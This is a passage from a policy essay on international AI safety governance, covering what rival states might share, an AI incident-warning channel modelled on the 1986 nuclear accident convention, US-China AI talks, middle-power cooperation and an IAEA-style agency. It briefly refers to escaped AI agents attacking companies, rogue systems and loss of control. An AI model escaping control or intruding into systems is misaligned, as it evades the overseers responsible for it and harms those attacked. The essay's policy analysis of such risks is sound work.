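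Excluding China also encourages it to build its own institutions. WAICO's founders signed their agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, the same month the Network met in Seoul without China. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing from the Washington think tank Brookings, covers that period. Countries in neither camp may have to choose which standards to follow, or pay to follow both.

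### Sharing only methods, warnings and standards

There is a middle option between full association and exclusion, in which rivals exchange only what each would want the other to know. The table shows how this might work for an AI safety body, as inferred from the sharing rules that institutes already use.

| What the body might share with a rival | Share it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards and software | Yes | Much of it is public already, and common methods make results comparable |
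| Warnings about dangerous incidents | Yes | The harm can cross borders within hours |
| Results for released models | The public version | An earlier copy would help an attacker as much as a defender |
| Ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities | No | They could help the rival build or misuse a stronger model |
| Results for unreleased models | No | They reveal what a competitor is about to launch |

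The best precedent for the second row is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded, and both the US and the Soviet Union signed. It requires states to tell others promptly about an accident that could spread radiation across borders, but not to share reactor designs.

However, radiation is easier to detect than an escaped AI agent. The Soviet authorities acknowledged the Chernobyl accident only after monitors in Sweden picked up the fallout. A company attacked by an AI agent might notice the intrusion but be unable to tell which country's laboratory the agent came from. A warning system for AI would therefore depend more on governments' honesty than one for nuclear accidents, and a government might stay silent to hide how capable its models were.

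The US and China have taken a first step towards a formal dialogue on AI. On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent and trade representative Jamieson Greer discussed setting one up with Chinese officials, ahead of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington (Mueller, 2026, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). China's commerce ministry then said that the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue during the trade talks (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

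At their summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

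A channel for reporting incidents falls far short of exchanging test results, and the first dialogue took place within the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. Switzerland lost its place in EU research because that place was similarly tied to other issues. Still, the agreement weakens the argument that rivals cannot cooperate on AI safety at all. Washington was also opening this channel to its main rival while keeping new models from UK AISI, which makes sense only if sharing a warning is very different from sharing a test result.

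In October 2026 about 400 scientists from 34 countries proposed an international body for this narrower task. It would set standards for containing AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, which the scientists wanted governments to make public eventually (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them, did not, and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. Even if he is right, a shared record would help, since engineers in other industries learn from each other's failures. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said a few days earlier that the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems, but under that law the EU gets no reports of incidents inside a Chinese laboratory with no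 European business.

### Cooperation among middle powers

Countries such as the UK, France, Germany and Canada could also build something without waiting for Washington or Beijing. In April 2026 Kendall named these countries as partners in shaping AI, which the US and China dominate. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), published in October, says that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and that the UK should help them do it. In June, Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) said that such countries did better in earlier cyber crises when they worked together.

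These governments could pool their testing of models with downloadable weights. They might also bargain jointly with developers, who want to sell in all their markets. But they would still depend on American companies for the newest closed models, as the UK's institute does.

They also find it hard to act together. Brookings gives the example of Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Its 24 signatories include Japan and South Korea, and the EU joined in late June 2026 after France at first opposed it. Brookings concludes that middle powers fall back on frameworks convened by Washington when they have not built their own.

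The main alternative is alignment, in which a country commits itself to the American or the Chinese AI ecosystem in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Chatham House describes this as the most coherent choice for many middle powers. But the guarantee can fail, as Britain found in September 2026 despite its close ties to the US. An aligned country might still do better than one with no patron, so a government could reasonably align itself for access to chips and models while joining other middle powers for testing.

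The UK will try to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to bring in the US and China. The G20 has the advantage of including both countries, along with India, Brazil and South Africa. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the prime minister has proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks the UK can lead on guardrails against losing control of AI, but only if the US and China take part.

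The G20 could endorse an association scheme but not run one, because it has no treaty and no legal personality. An endorsement will be difficult to get, because the White House opposes global governance of AI, as EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) noted in October. Incident reporting looks like the most promising part of a scheme, since the US and China have already accepted a version of it between themselves.

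A serious accident might persuade governments to cooperate faster than a summit would. Chatham House (2026) argues that the US and China put national advantage first and that coordination is close to impossible under present conditions. It therefore recommends that governments and companies prepare for an AI-driven crisis and plan how to turn one into cooperation. Governments quickly agreed the nuclear notification convention after Chernobyl, which supports this view. It would be useful to have a model association agreement drafted and discussed before such a crisis.

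### A body modelled on the nuclear agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), by contrast, admits almost every state as a member, so hardly any needs association. It promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The US and the Soviet Union both joined when it was founded in 1957, and it now has about 180 member states.

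*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an AI equivalent of the IAEA that would grow out of the Network in stages. The institutes would first run joint evaluations. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits, start monitoring compliance, and finally try out audits of data centres. Like the IAEA, the agency would also spread the benefits of AI.

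Belfield's proposal would encourage countries to join by letting them import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their system of regulation. This might work because few companies can make such chips. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Losing access to imports would matter less to China, which has been building its own chip industry to escape American export controls.

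A country that turned down association with a testing body would lose some information, but one that stayed out of Belfield's agency would lose access to the hardware for training large models. An associate with no vote would then face a severe form of Norway's problem, which is a good argument for giving every participating state a vote.

Even with universal membership, some countries would have more influence and access to information than others. A board of 35 states makes the IAEA's main decisions, and 13 of its seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology. Inspectors keep their detailed findings confidential, so an ordinary member does not see the inspection files on its neighbours. An AI agency built this way would give a poor country a vote in a general assembly, training, and a share in the safeguards, but probably not test reports on frontier models.

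Confidentiality also let rivals belong to the IAEA. The agency does not ask the nuclear powers to share their weapon designs, and they can keep their arsenals away from its inspectors. An AI agency that included both the US and China would similarly have to avoid the information each country most wanted to protect.

Inspection would be harder, too. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but a model can be copied without anything going missing. Belfield therefore focuses on the large data centres needed for training, and acknowledges that the case weakens if developers can spread training over many sites or need much less computing power. Either way, the agency would have little control over models whose weights are already online.

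Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would not accept it as a member state, so even a near-universal agency would need some form of association for it. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA in the early 1970s, but the agency still inspects its nuclear sites under agreements that involve the US. Taiwan was also an observer at the World Health Organization's annual assembly from 2009 to 2016, under the name Chinese Taipei. The invitations stopped after Taiwanese voters elected a government that China disliked.
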